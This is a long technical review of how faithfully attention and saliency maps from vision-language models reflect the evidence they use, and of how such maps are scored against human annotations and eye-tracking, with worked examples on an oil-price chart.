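This mistake is especially easy to make with charts, because an edge detector run on the oil chart would pick out the line, the axes and the lettering, which are the parts a careful reader uses. Grad-CAM passed the test with classifiers, but the attention-guided version might not pass on charts. The same test would be easy to run on ChartGemma.

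The dispute over whether attention weights can be faithful began with text-only models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation. They also found alternative weights that preserved the predictions, but these did poorly on a diagnostic test they designed, so the existence of alternatives didn't make the original weights useless. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits.

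Whether a VLM's attention maps show which parts of an image it used seems to vary with the model and the choice of heads. The most discouraging results come from chest X-rays, where Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, call the heatmaps "reassuring but not faithful". They hid each of 256 image patches in turn and compared the effects with attention maps. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17. Multiplying attention by gradients didn't help. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for attention were slightly positive but close to zero.

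One of the models tested, LLaVA-RAD, did show a positive correlation of 0.14 between its attention and the effects of hiding patches, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. The two matched only in that both were close to zero, so a correlation like this is meaningful only if the model uses the image.

Other results better support using attention to identify the regions a model used. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component that selects image regions as it reasons. It reports that hiding the regions with the most attention cut accuracy on a visual search test by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for random regions. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered the accuracy of two VLMs by 8.2 and 11.3 points. However, how sharply the models' attention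 was focused barely predicted whether their answers were correct.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, either. Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers of several VLMs attended to the right evidence even when the answer was wrong. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for charts. Researchers could recover the correct coordinates of data points from a model's image encoder even when the model answered incorrectly, which suggests that the information was lost on its way to the language model. ChartGemma may have made this kind of mistake on the question about peanuts in Seoul.

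Dong and Crisan also argue that a map would reveal a memorised answer, because the model would fail to pick out the relevant part of the chart. That seems too optimistic, since a model could attend to the August point because the question mentions August and still take the price from memory. Charts that contradict well-known facts, like those of Lee and colleagues, are a more direct test.

### Locations and reasoning that the model states

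The simplest approach is to ask the model to point to its evidence, draw a box around it or explain its reasoning. The reply is easy to compare with human annotations. A researcher can also check whether the location or value it gives is correct, but checking whether the model relied on that evidence is much harder.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models look at an image again when they say they will. They let a model reason about an image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, and at the same moment swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. A model that checked should have noticed the swap. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after a swap. When the user sent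 a new message asking it to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could use the new image, but saying it would check did not make it do so.

A model can also state the right values and then use different ones to calculate its answer. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a model that correctly reads two angles in a figure as 55 degrees, then uses 125 degrees for one of them in its calculation. On the oil chart, this would mean stating the right prices and subtracting different ones. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also found cases where attention was on the right region but the text described it wrongly.

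Berger and colleagues trained a model to attend to the regions it mentioned. Its reasoning became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. To check whether its attention had also changed, they ran the original and trained models on identical text. In the two heads used for training, attention to the mentioned regions had not increased, although it rose slightly across the layer as a whole. The model had mostly learned to write text that fitted its existing attention, which shows that agreement between text and attention can improve because the text changed.

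A model can also produce a sequence of fixations on request. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) asked VLMs to simulate where a described person would look on a web page, and for how long. In one version, the model first wrote a note on what would interest that person. In that version, changing irrelevant details, such as an interest in knitting or the person's sleep schedule, shifted the simulated gaze in 12 of 15 tests. These sequences predict someone else's gaze, so even a very human-looking one would not show which parts of the page the model itself used.

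Researchers can study closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, only by hiding regions or asking the model. Even these methods depend on what the developer allows. AnswerMap worked on GPT-6-sol because its interface gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but Shi and colleagues had to leave out closed models because they couldn't swap the image partway through the reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a near-perfect VLAT score, but it is closed, so nobody outside Google can compare its attention with human gaze. Attention maps are available for open models such as ChartGemma, which is much smaller and makes many more mistakes.

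## What is Shared Interest, and what does it measure?

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) proposed three scores for how well a saliency map agrees with a human reference, all of which measure the overlap between two sets. They worked on photographs, skin lesions and beer reviews, not charts. They wanted to replace the common practice of drawing conclusions about a whole model from looking at a few saliency maps, often chosen ad hoc. With a score for every image, an analyst can sort thousands of them and see how often a pattern occurs.

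### Three ways to score an overlap

Let G be the set of features that people marked as important, and S the set that a saliency method identifies as important to the model. In an image the features are pixels or patches, and in a text they are words. The three scores are:

- IoU coverage (intersection over union) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

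G ∩ S contains the features in both sets, G ∪ S contains those in at least one, and vertical bars mean the number of features in a set. Ground truth coverage is the share of human-marked features that are also salient to the model, and saliency coverage is the share of the model's salient features that people marked. In machine learning, these are usually called recall and precision, respectively.

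Suppose the oil chart is divided into 100 patches. For the question about the rise from April to August, annotators mark 8 patches: the two points on the line, their two month labels and four patches of the price axis. The model's map highlights 12 patches, including 6 of those 8. Together the two sets contain 8 + 12 − 6 = 14 patches, so IoU is 6/14 = 0.43, ground truth coverage is 6/8 = 0.75 and saliency coverage is 6/12 = 0.50.

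If the map instead covers the whole chart, ground truth coverage rises to its maximum of 1, even though the map no longer distinguishes the evidence from anything else. The other two scores fall to 8/100 = 0.08. Saliency coverage is just as easy to raise by shrinking the map, since a map of one patch scores 1 if that patch is among the 8.

IoU penalises both extremes. Whenever the sets overlap, the three scores are related by

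1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1,

so IoU can never be higher than the lower of the other two. But it doesn't show what kind of mismatch there is. A map of one correct patch has an IoU of 1/8 = 0.125, and so does a map of 64 patches that includes all 8.

### From a heat map to a set

Most saliency methods give each patch a continuous value, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before they can calculate these scores, though other scores work on continuous maps directly. The cut-off can be based on the values alone, for example by keeping patches with values more than one standard deviation above the mean. For LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the effects, Boggust and colleagues kept the five segments that most supported the prediction.

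The other option is to add features one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model can make its original prediction from those features alone (with 85% confidence in the beer-review experiments). This takes more model runs, but it shows that the chosen features were enough for the model to make that prediction.

The cut-off can change the scores a lot. Suppose people marked eight patches on the oil chart. The four most salient patches are all among those eight, the top 12 include six of them, and the top 50 include all eight.

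| Patches kept | Marked patches among them | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top 12 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Top 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

All three rows describe the same map, and the strictest cut-off gives the highest IoU. Boggust and colleagues found the opposite on photographs of vehicles, where stricter cut-offs lowered IoU. The size of the target probably explains the difference. A vehicle can fill much of a photograph, so a small set of pixels can't cover it. A chart question needs only a few patches, and a loose cut-off easily selects many others.

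Keeping a fixed number of patches also caps the scores. With five patches, ground truth coverage can't exceed 5/8 on the oil question, and saliency coverage can't exceed 2/5 on a question that needs only two patches. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise against fixed sizes when the marked regions vary a lot, as they do between chart questions. They also warn that scores are comparable only when they come from the same saliency method and the same way of setting the cut-off.

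### Eight patterns

The researchers sorted images and reviews by their scores, inspected them, and identified eight patterns, each a combination of scores and a correct or incorrect answer. They then checked that the patterns recurred with other models and datasets. The examples in the table are invented and use the oil question with the eight marked patches above.

| Pattern | Answer | Scores | Illustration |
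|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | The map covers the two points, their labels and the axis, and little else |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | The map covers only the two points |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | The map covers only a caption that gives the size of the rise |
| Context dependent | Right | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The map covers all the marked patches and the rest of the line |
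| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The map covers the right places, but the model misjudges August's height |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | The map covers only the August point and its label, and the model gives August's price instead of the rise |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | The map covers only January, and the model gives January's price |
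| Context confusion | Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The map covers all the marked patches and the March point, and the model subtracts March's price |

Each pattern can have several causes, so it calls for further checking. In one sufficient subset case, an image classifier recognised a tractor, apparently from its tyre. That could be a sensible shortcut or a sign that the model will fail when the tyres are out of view. In a sufficient context case, the salient region for "snowmobile" was a helmet. Confusers sometimes result from a bad label rather than a model error, as when the model classified a photograph labelled "moped" as a motor scooter.

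On charts, a confuser is more likely to be a real misreading. Dong and Crisan did not calculate Shared Interest scores, but one of their examples fits the pattern well. When asked which city's metro system on a bubble chart had the most stations, ChartGemma gave the most weight to Shanghai, the correct city, but answered Beijing.

The patterns are loosely defined. There are no fixed values for "high" and "low", so researchers have to choose them from the spread of scores that their own method produces. In the cut-off example, if the model answers correctly, the case could count as sufficient subset with the top 4 patches marked and would count as context dependent with the top 50. Some patterns also overlap. A map of one marked patch has a saliency coverage of 1 but an IoU of only 0.125, so it meets the definitions of both sufficient subset and sufficient context. Requiring all three scores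 to be near zero for sufficient context and distractor would remove this overlap.

A high overlap also does not show that the subset was sufficient, or that a "human aligned" model reasoned as a person would. Establishing sufficiency requires a test such as the 85% rule, and even then the scores do not measure how the model used the features.

### Who has tried it

The evidence that the patterns help people comes from two interviews and a demonstration. None of them involved charts or a VLM.

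In the first interview, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes with a model the researchers had trained to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 82%. The researchers used outlines of the lesions as G and LIME's top five segments as S, and showed him examples of each pattern. The human-aligned cases gave him some confidence in the model. He was also intrigued by context-dependent cases, which a strict reading of the scores would have counted against the model. In these cases, the salient region extended into the surrounding skin, which interested him because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a lesion.

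Other images changed his mind by showing that the model often relied on surrounding skin or on artefacts in the photographs, some of which appeared only in benign examples. He concluded, "I would discard the model." In MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*, Boggust says the method is valuable because it let him decide this confidently in half an hour. The paper argues that he might have missed the problem if he had looked at random images. That is plausible, but no comparison group did so.

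The other participant was a machine-learning researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets, the saliency method under examination, and whose team had calculated an equivalent of saliency coverage in earlier work. The researcher spent 45 minutes going through beer reviews from which a model had predicted a score for the beer's appearance. Most of the model's salient words fell within the sentences that people had marked, which was reassuring. But the word "beautiful" alone was sometimes enough for the model's prediction, even though it could just as easily describe the taste. Some low Shared Interest scores came from incomplete or incorrect human annotations, a problem the researcher had never noticed before. Mismatches can therefore reveal faults in the human reference as well as in the model.

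In the demonstration, the researchers reversed the procedure, starting from part of a photograph rather than from the model's answer. They selected a region and looked for which of the model's 1,000 classes had saliency maps that overlapped it most. On a picture of an otterhound, selecting the dog's face and body returned three other dog breeds, and selecting only the snout still returned dogs. A person's hat returned kinds of hat, the stone wall returned "cliff", and a hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". Researchers could do something similar on a multiple-choice chart question, using the maps for each option, but a model that answers freely has no fixed list of answers to search.

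### When the saliency method decides the result

Shared Interest can't correct a saliency map that misrepresents the model. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that making saliency maps faithful is a separate research problem and that their scores, which work with any saliency method, will improve as those methods do. This is a fair defence of the formulas, but anyone using them now has to choose a saliency method, and that choice can determine which model appears more human.

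Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested this on 100 photographs with masks that combined several people's judgements of which regions were important. They compared two convolutional networks, which use an older design that scans images with small filters, with two attention-based models. They made maps for each model with two saliency methods. The table gives the average IoU.

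| Model | Design | XRAI maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | Attention-based | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | Attention-based | 0.079 | 0.264 |

Swin ranks last under XRAI and first under Grad-CAM, although the model and the human masks are the same. Morrison and colleagues summarise the result as convolutional networks matching people better than transformers do under XRAI, and worse under Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM claim is true only of Swin. On average, the convolutional networks score slightly higher under Grad-CAM too, at 0.20 against 0.18 for the transformers.

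The same problem appears on a larger scale in *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024), which averages IoU over whole datasets to give each model a single score. Scores for 195 image classifiers ranged from 0 to 0.2 with a simple gradient method. Scores for the 150 models that supported Grad-CAM ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 with that method. Transformers, which include most VLMs, scored lower than convolutional networks, but this is partly because transformers' gradient maps follow the edges of patches, so comparing the two families by this score would be misleading.

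Still, the scores can detect a real difference when researchers use the same method throughout. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images in which the colour indicated the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both models were more than 98% accurate when the colours matched the digits. But the most salient pixel was on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first model, compared with 69.9% for the model trained with random colours. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test images, the first model's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

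This is stronger evidence than the interviews because the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted. It also shows that an absolute score means little, since even the model that relied on the digits had an average IoU of only 0.29. A high score doesn't guarantee a good model either. Among the 195 classifiers, some less accurate models had high overlap with people and some accurate ones had low overlap. Overlap also didn't predict how well the models adapted to a new set of images.

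### One box for scattered evidence

Shared Interest also depends on human annotations of images, which take time to make and rarely come with real-world data. Boggust and colleagues argue that the effort is worthwhile for important uses, and that a few annotated examples may be enough for research.

More seriously, G may not represent how people make the decision. Many image datasets draw a box around the labelled object, but someone may recognise a dog from its face alone, or need to see the ice rink to recognise a small black object as a hockey puck. The researchers accept this, and expect the scores to become more informative as datasets record human decisions in more detail. Until then, a high IoU with a box mainly shows that the model's salient region matched the object.

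Boxes fit charts even less well. An object in a photograph is usually in one place, while the evidence for a chart question may include a mark, part of an axis and a legend on the far side of the image. The evidence also changes with the question, so one annotation per chart isn't enough.

Suppose the oil chart's 100 patches form a 10 by 10 grid, and the smallest single box around the 8 necessary patches is 8 patches wide and 8 high. The box contains 64 patches, 56 of them unnecessary. A model whose map covers exactly the 8 necessary patches has an IoU of 8/64 = 0.125 with the box, and with a correct answer it would count as a sufficient subset. A model whose map covers the entire box has an IoU of 1 and would count as human aligned, even though its map is less precise.

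Marking each element separately fixes this but makes the scores sensitive to small errors. If every salient patch is one column to the right of the correct one, the overlap could be zero, even though a person would call the map nearly right. The scores also weight all patches equally. Missing the August point removes one-eighth of the ground truth coverage, half as much as missing two of the four axis patches, but the question can't be answered without August.

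One solution is to calculate coverage separately for the points, the labels and the axis, and check that the map includes some of each. Bang and colleagues did something similar with faces. They trained three models to recognise smiles, each 92 or 93% accurate, and compared their maps with separate outlines of the hair, eyes, mouth, nose and skin. The most salient point was in the mouth in 84% of images for one model and in the nose in 54% for another, while the third used both fairly often. A single outline of the mouth would have made the second model look misaligned, although people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face.

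### Comparing confusions instead of regions

Three of the four researchers behind Shared Interest later helped develop *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024), a method that doesn't use saliency maps. It compares how a model distributes probability across possible answers with how people group concepts. The human reference is a graph that links specific concepts to general ones, such as oak to tree. The method places the model's probability for each answer on the graph and adds up the probabilities at each higher level.

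Suppose an image classifier gives one kind of tree a probability of 60% and two other kinds 20% each. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy (−Σ v log₂ v, where v is each probability), is 1.37 bits. One level up in the graph of concepts, all the probability belongs to "tree" and the uncertainty is zero. If the same percentages belong to an elephant, a mushroom and a chair, moving up a level doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The abstraction match is the difference in entropy between levels, and a large difference means that the model mostly confuses things people consider similar. Two other measures show which pairs of concepts the model confuses most often, and whether it uses one part of the graph more than another, for example by giving specific answers more often than general ones.

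The researchers studied a small image classifier with 67.7% accuracy and counted the cases in which it settled on one answer or one general category. These cases made up nearly half of its decisions but only 18% of its mistakes, so most mistakes involved confusion between categories that people keep apart. Some of that confusion was reasonable. For example, the graph separated sharks from whales on biological grounds, but they look much alike in an image 32 pixels wide.

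The researchers also interviewed seven experts, three who studied language models and four who worked with the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses. The medical experts examined a dataset of human-assigned codes rather than a model. As with the beer reviews, the comparison exposed a problem on the human side, in this case too many "unspecified" codes. The World Health Organization had already tried to reduce this weakness in a newer edition of the coding system.

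The method depends on uncertainty, so it reveals little about a model that is confidently right. It also needs a graph that people have already agreed on, and a shared graph leaves out differences between individuals. Boggust and colleagues didn't apply it to charts, but a chart version could group the possible answers by the mistake behind them, perhaps starting from the translation, encoding and decoding barriers that Nobre and colleagues identified. But different mistakes can produce the same number. The participant who answered that peanuts in Seoul cost 40 dollars had misunderstood the segment's edges, but someone who read the top edge and forgot to subtract the bottom one could give the same answer.

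## Can a model score well without attending as people do?

Shared Interest needs a cut-off to turn a saliency map into a set of patches. Many gaze studies instead compare the model's map with the human map value by value. This avoids one arbitrary choice, but the available scores define similarity differently. On at least one of them, a model can come close to the human ceiling even though its map is spread nearly evenly over almost the whole image.

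### Five scores for continuous maps

Let hᵢ be the share of people's looking time that falls in region i of an image, and mᵢ the model's share for the same region. Each set of shares adds up to 1.

| Score | Calculation | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of h and m, divided by the product of their standard deviations | High and low values in the same places | How strong the model's contrasts are overall |
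| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the regions' ranks | The same order of importance | How much more one region matters than the next |
| Histogram intersection | Σ min(hᵢ, mᵢ) | Similar amounts of weight in each region | Where the misplaced weight went |
| KL divergence (0 is a perfect match) | Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ/mᵢ) | Enough weight wherever people looked | How the model divides weight among regions nobody looked at |
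| Log-likelihood, in bits | Average of log₂(mᵢ/uᵢ) over people's fixations, where u is an even map | High values at the exact places people fixated | The same as KL divergence |

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) tested how such scores react to different errors. Pearson correlation penalises missed regions and wrongly highlighted ones equally, while intersection and KL divergence penalise misses more heavily. Setting a quarter of the important pixels to zero in perfect maps lowered Pearson correlation from 1 to 0.85 and intersection from 1 to 0.78. It raised KL divergence from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a map with the same value at every pixel.

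None of the five scores takes distance into account. If a model highlights July on the oil chart when people looked at August, it gets no more credit than if it had highlighted the title, unless the blur around the two points overlaps.

Log-likelihood is the easiest metric to interpret. A score of 1 bit means that, on average, the model gives the places people fixated twice the probability that an even map does. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge point out in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) that a model that always predicted the correct quarter of the image would score 2 bits.

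Log-likelihood also uses the fixations themselves. The other scores use a blurred map of them as the target, so changing the blur changes the model's score, as happened when Salamatian and colleagues widened theirs. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) explains that with log-likelihood, the blur affects only the estimate of the human ceiling. The drawback is that the model's map must give probabilities for where people will look, and nobody trains attention weights to do this. Kümmerer and colleagues therefore rescaled each model's map to fit the fixations before scoring it.

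### Two maps, two winners

Suppose people answering the oil question divide their looking time as in the first row below, and two models produce maps A and B.

| | August point | April point | Price axis | Month labels | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Map A | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.196 |
| Map B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Map A puts the regions in the right order but barely distinguishes them. Map B clearly picks out the August point but ranks the price axis above the April point.

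| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Pearson | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Intersection | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.02 bits | 0.55 bits |

A scores higher than B only on Spearman correlation. An even map would also have an intersection of 0.60, so A's order adds practically nothing to that score. If fixations fall in the same proportions as people's looking time, the human map scores 0.65 bits, of which B achieves 83% and A 3%.

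A small shift in attention can also badly distort KL divergence. If B's 0.02 on the title moves to the August point, Spearman stays at 0.9 and intersection drops only to 0.83, but KL divergence becomes infinite because people spent 4% of their time on the title and B now has a zero there. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant. With the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use, KL divergence is 1.34, three times as bad as A's.

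Spearman correlation has a different weakness on charts. Most patches are background, and their order almost entirely determines the score, even though it comes largely from stray glances and the edges of the blur. Suppose the oil chart has 100 patches and only 8 matter. A model that reverses the order of those 8 but ranks the other 92 exactly as the gaze map does scores 0.999, while one that ranks the 8 correctly but reverses the 92 scores −0.56.

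In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) chose ranks because a single setting, called temperature, can make the same attention map sharp or diffuse, and they didn't want that setting to affect the result. But this also means the score can't detect whether a model concentrates its attention on anything.

### Nearly even maps that match human gaze

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters in practice, using four small captioning models. Each model has an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The four models pair each of two encoders with each of two decoders, and all were trained on the same data with the same settings. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT). The decoders were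 an LSTM, an older design that writes one word at a time while carrying forward a summary of the text so far, and a Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

The researchers recorded the eye movements of 49 students looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the "describe" task, 22 students described the whole scene. In the "social" task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models wrote captions for the same two tasks.

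To score a model, the researchers averaged the Spearman correlations between its attention map and each student's gaze map. The human ceiling, the average correlation between two students' gaze maps, was only 0.27 on the social task and 0.25 on the describe task. The researchers also used entropy to calculate the effective number of patches, out of 196, that each map covered. A map spread evenly over 20 patches, with nothing elsewhere, would count as 20.

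| Encoder and decoder | Share of ceiling, social | Share of ceiling, describe | Effective number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 195 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 195 |
| CNN and Transformer | 74% | 60% | 91–118 |
| ViT and Transformer | 57% | 47% | 121–148 |
| People | – | – | 18 (social), 26 (describe) |

The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of encoder for 9%. The models that best matched people's gaze had the least concentrated attention. Like map A, their maps rank the regions in roughly the right order but give them almost equal attention.

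These maps are doubtful evidence that the LSTM decoders select particular patches. For each word, the decoder receives an attention-weighted average of the image patches. When the 196 weights are almost equal, this is close to a plain average of the whole image. The small differences in weight that brought the score to 89% of the ceiling may have had very little effect on the caption.

Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps do well because people have to explore a photograph before they know what is worth describing. A model doesn't need to explore, but a map that covers more of the image can account for some of people's exploratory fixations. Breadth can't fully explain a Spearman score, though, because a perfectly even map has no ranking to correlate. A smooth map may also help by ranking the less important patches sensibly, for instance by how close they are to the main subject,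 whereas a sharp map may leave them in a nearly arbitrary order.

The researchers tested part of this by blurring each model's map, using the amount of blur that worked best for that model on held-out images. Blurring raised every score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. On the social task, it narrowed the gap between the two models with CNN encoders from 15 points to 7. Smoothness therefore explains some of the LSTM decoders' advantage, but they still scored higher in every comparison.

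The LSTM decoders also beat the Transformer decoders on five other scores, including Pearson correlation, intersection and one that discounts a general preference for the centre of the image. They did so with both encoders and on both tasks, 20 comparisons in all, so the result doesn't depend on using ranks. The intersection result is weaker evidence, though. A map that effectively covers 195 of 196 patches is so close to even that its intersection with any human map can differ from an even map's by only about 0.05. An even map would have scored nearly as well on intersection as the LSTM decoders, and might have beaten the Transformer decoders.

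Christian and colleagues see the Transformer decoders as more human in two other respects, because their attention was sharper and changed more between the two tasks. The sharpness is clear from the table, although even the sharpest model spread its attention over several times as many patches as people did. The evidence on task changes is weaker, because the Transformer maps changed far more than people's did. The correlation between the social and describe maps of the same photograph was 0.66 for people, 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM decoders, and 0.34 and 0.35 for the Transformer decoders, so the LSTM decoders were closer to the human figure. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure comes from group averages, which are less noisy than individual maps, and the models had extra training before the social task.

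The experiment also can't show why the decoders differed. The Transformer decoders had four layers and more parameters than the one-layer LSTM decoders, so size or depth could explain the difference.

The result was different again when the researchers used the attention maps to predict brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs in an earlier study. The choice of decoder made no overall difference this time, and the models with CNN encoders made better predictions. Prediction was worst in the parietal cortex, where the researchers had expected it to be best because that region helps direct attention. But the people in the scanner had kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph while judging whether they had seen it before, which is a very different task from describing it.

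### What a map of the centre would score

People tend to look at the middle of a photograph, partly because photographers put the subject there. A model can therefore partly match their gaze without using the image's content. To measure this effect, Christian and colleagues predicted gaze on each of 200 photographs from people's average gaze over the other 199. They then used partial correlation to recalculate the scores with this central tendency removed.

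| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| GBVS (visual contrast only) | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

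All figures are shares of the human ceiling, recalculated for the last two columns. On the describe task, the average gaze map scored higher than all four captioning models without using the photograph. On the social task, simple outlines of the people in each picture scored 98%. The outlines don't show which person someone chose or what that person was looking at, so a model could score very highly on this task just by finding people.

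Molmo and Qwen3.5 are general-purpose VLMs with 7 and 9 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the CNN–LSTM model. Christian and colleagues describe the small model's alignment as comparable to that of the two VLMs, which is fair for the uncorrected scores. Once the centre is removed, Molmo leads by 10 points on the social task and 35 on the describe task, as much more of the small model's score came from the centre. The LSTM decoders still scored higher than the Transformer decoders after the correction, although one of the four differences was no longer statistically significant.

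Das and colleagues had found the same problem a decade earlier. They asked people to sharpen the parts of blurred photographs needed to answer a question, then compared the resulting maps with the attention maps of early question-answering models. The best model had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while a blob at the center of the image had 0.46. When they removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the best model fell to 0.11. A saliency model built to predict where people look without a task fell from 0.50 to −0.06, so the question-answering model's attention did contain some information about the question.

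The choice of baseline can also change how good a model appears. In Kümmerer and colleagues' data, other people's fixations on the same photograph scored 2.1 bits, and a map of general viewing habits scored 0.89 bits, or 42% of that. The best saliency model at the time scored 1.29 bits, which is 62% of the score from other people's fixations but closes only 34% of the gap between that score and the general map's.

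On some metrics, a central blob can predict where people look better than another person's fixations do. Bylinskii and colleagues compared the two on 300 photographs. The person did better on Pearson correlation (0.53 to 0.38), but the blob did better on intersection (0.45 to 0.38) and much better on KL divergence (1.24 to 6.19, where lower is better). One person looks at only a few places in two seconds, and intersection and KL divergence both penalize a map for leaving out places where others looked.

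### Choosing the most human-looking head

Each LSTM decoder produced one attention map per word, but the Transformer decoders produced 32, one for each attention head. Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched people. Selecting the highest-scoring head can inflate the result by chance. Suppose 32 heads each have a true correlation of 0.10 with human gaze, and random variation in the sample of images typically shifts each head's measured score by 0.05. If these errors are independent, the best head will score about 0.20 on average. With 784 heads, the number in Molmo, the best will score about 0.26, roughly the correlation between two students in this study.

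As with layers, the remedy is to choose the head on some images and test it on others. Christian and colleagues did this five times, choosing the head on 160 photographs and testing it on the other 40. The same head won every time in both Transformer decoders, and the researchers estimated that choosing the best head inflated the scores by no more than 0.003, so chance explains almost none of their results. The Transformer decoders also scored lower even though they had 32 opportunities to match people, while each LSTM decoder had one.

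The attention head that looks most human may do little for the model's answer, and testing on held-out images doesn't solve this problem. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found an example in 17 text-only language models. People and models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In every model, heads that attended to the odd one out, here the B, matched human gaze better than chance. The researchers then switched these heads off. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, switching off 800 of these heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Switching off 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%, and switching off the 800 that mattered most for the answer lowered it to zero.

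The odd one out was also the right answer in most of the patterns, so it isn't clear why people looked at it. Other heads may also have compensated for the missing ones. These were language models working with text, so VLMs reading charts could behave differently. Even so, the result shows that a head's attention can resemble human gaze without the model depending much on that head.

Which heads count as important also depends on the selection method. Gandikota and Bau compared the top ten heads from their method with those from two earlier methods for finding heads that attend to images. Their list shared one head with one of the earlier lists and none with the other, and the two earlier lists had no heads in common. A researcher who tried all three methods and reported the one whose heads attended most like people would be choosing the result, much as if they had tried every head.

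### Controls for charts

Shuffling the images is a good way to test whether a match depends on the image. Researchers score the model's map against human gaze from a different picture, which has the same blur and bias toward the center but the wrong content. Only the part of the original score above this baseline can come from the image.

They can shuffle the task in the same way. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used 4,887 photographs. Some people had searched them for an object, and others had tried to memorise them. The study asked two VLMs to point to where they would look under each instruction.

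When Qwen3-VL-32B was told to memorise the scene, its map correlated at 0.48 with the gaze of people memorising it and at 0.35 with the gaze of people searching it. The correlation for the wrong task was therefore almost three-quarters as high as for the right one. The gap was larger when the model was told to search. In photographs that didn't contain the object, its map correlated at 0.45 with searchers' gaze and 0.19 with memorisers' gaze, so the model was doing more than pointing at a visible target.

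Zhang also applied the same blur to the human and model maps. For a second test, which used attention weights, Zhang chose the layers using 54 pilot photographs, kept them fixed, and cleared two corners that attracted attention regardless of the image. The match was weaker than with the stated locations, but it still depended on the task. To test the order of the locations, Zhang compared each model's sequence with shuffled versions of it. In the search task, the real order matched people's hardly any better than the shuffled ones did.

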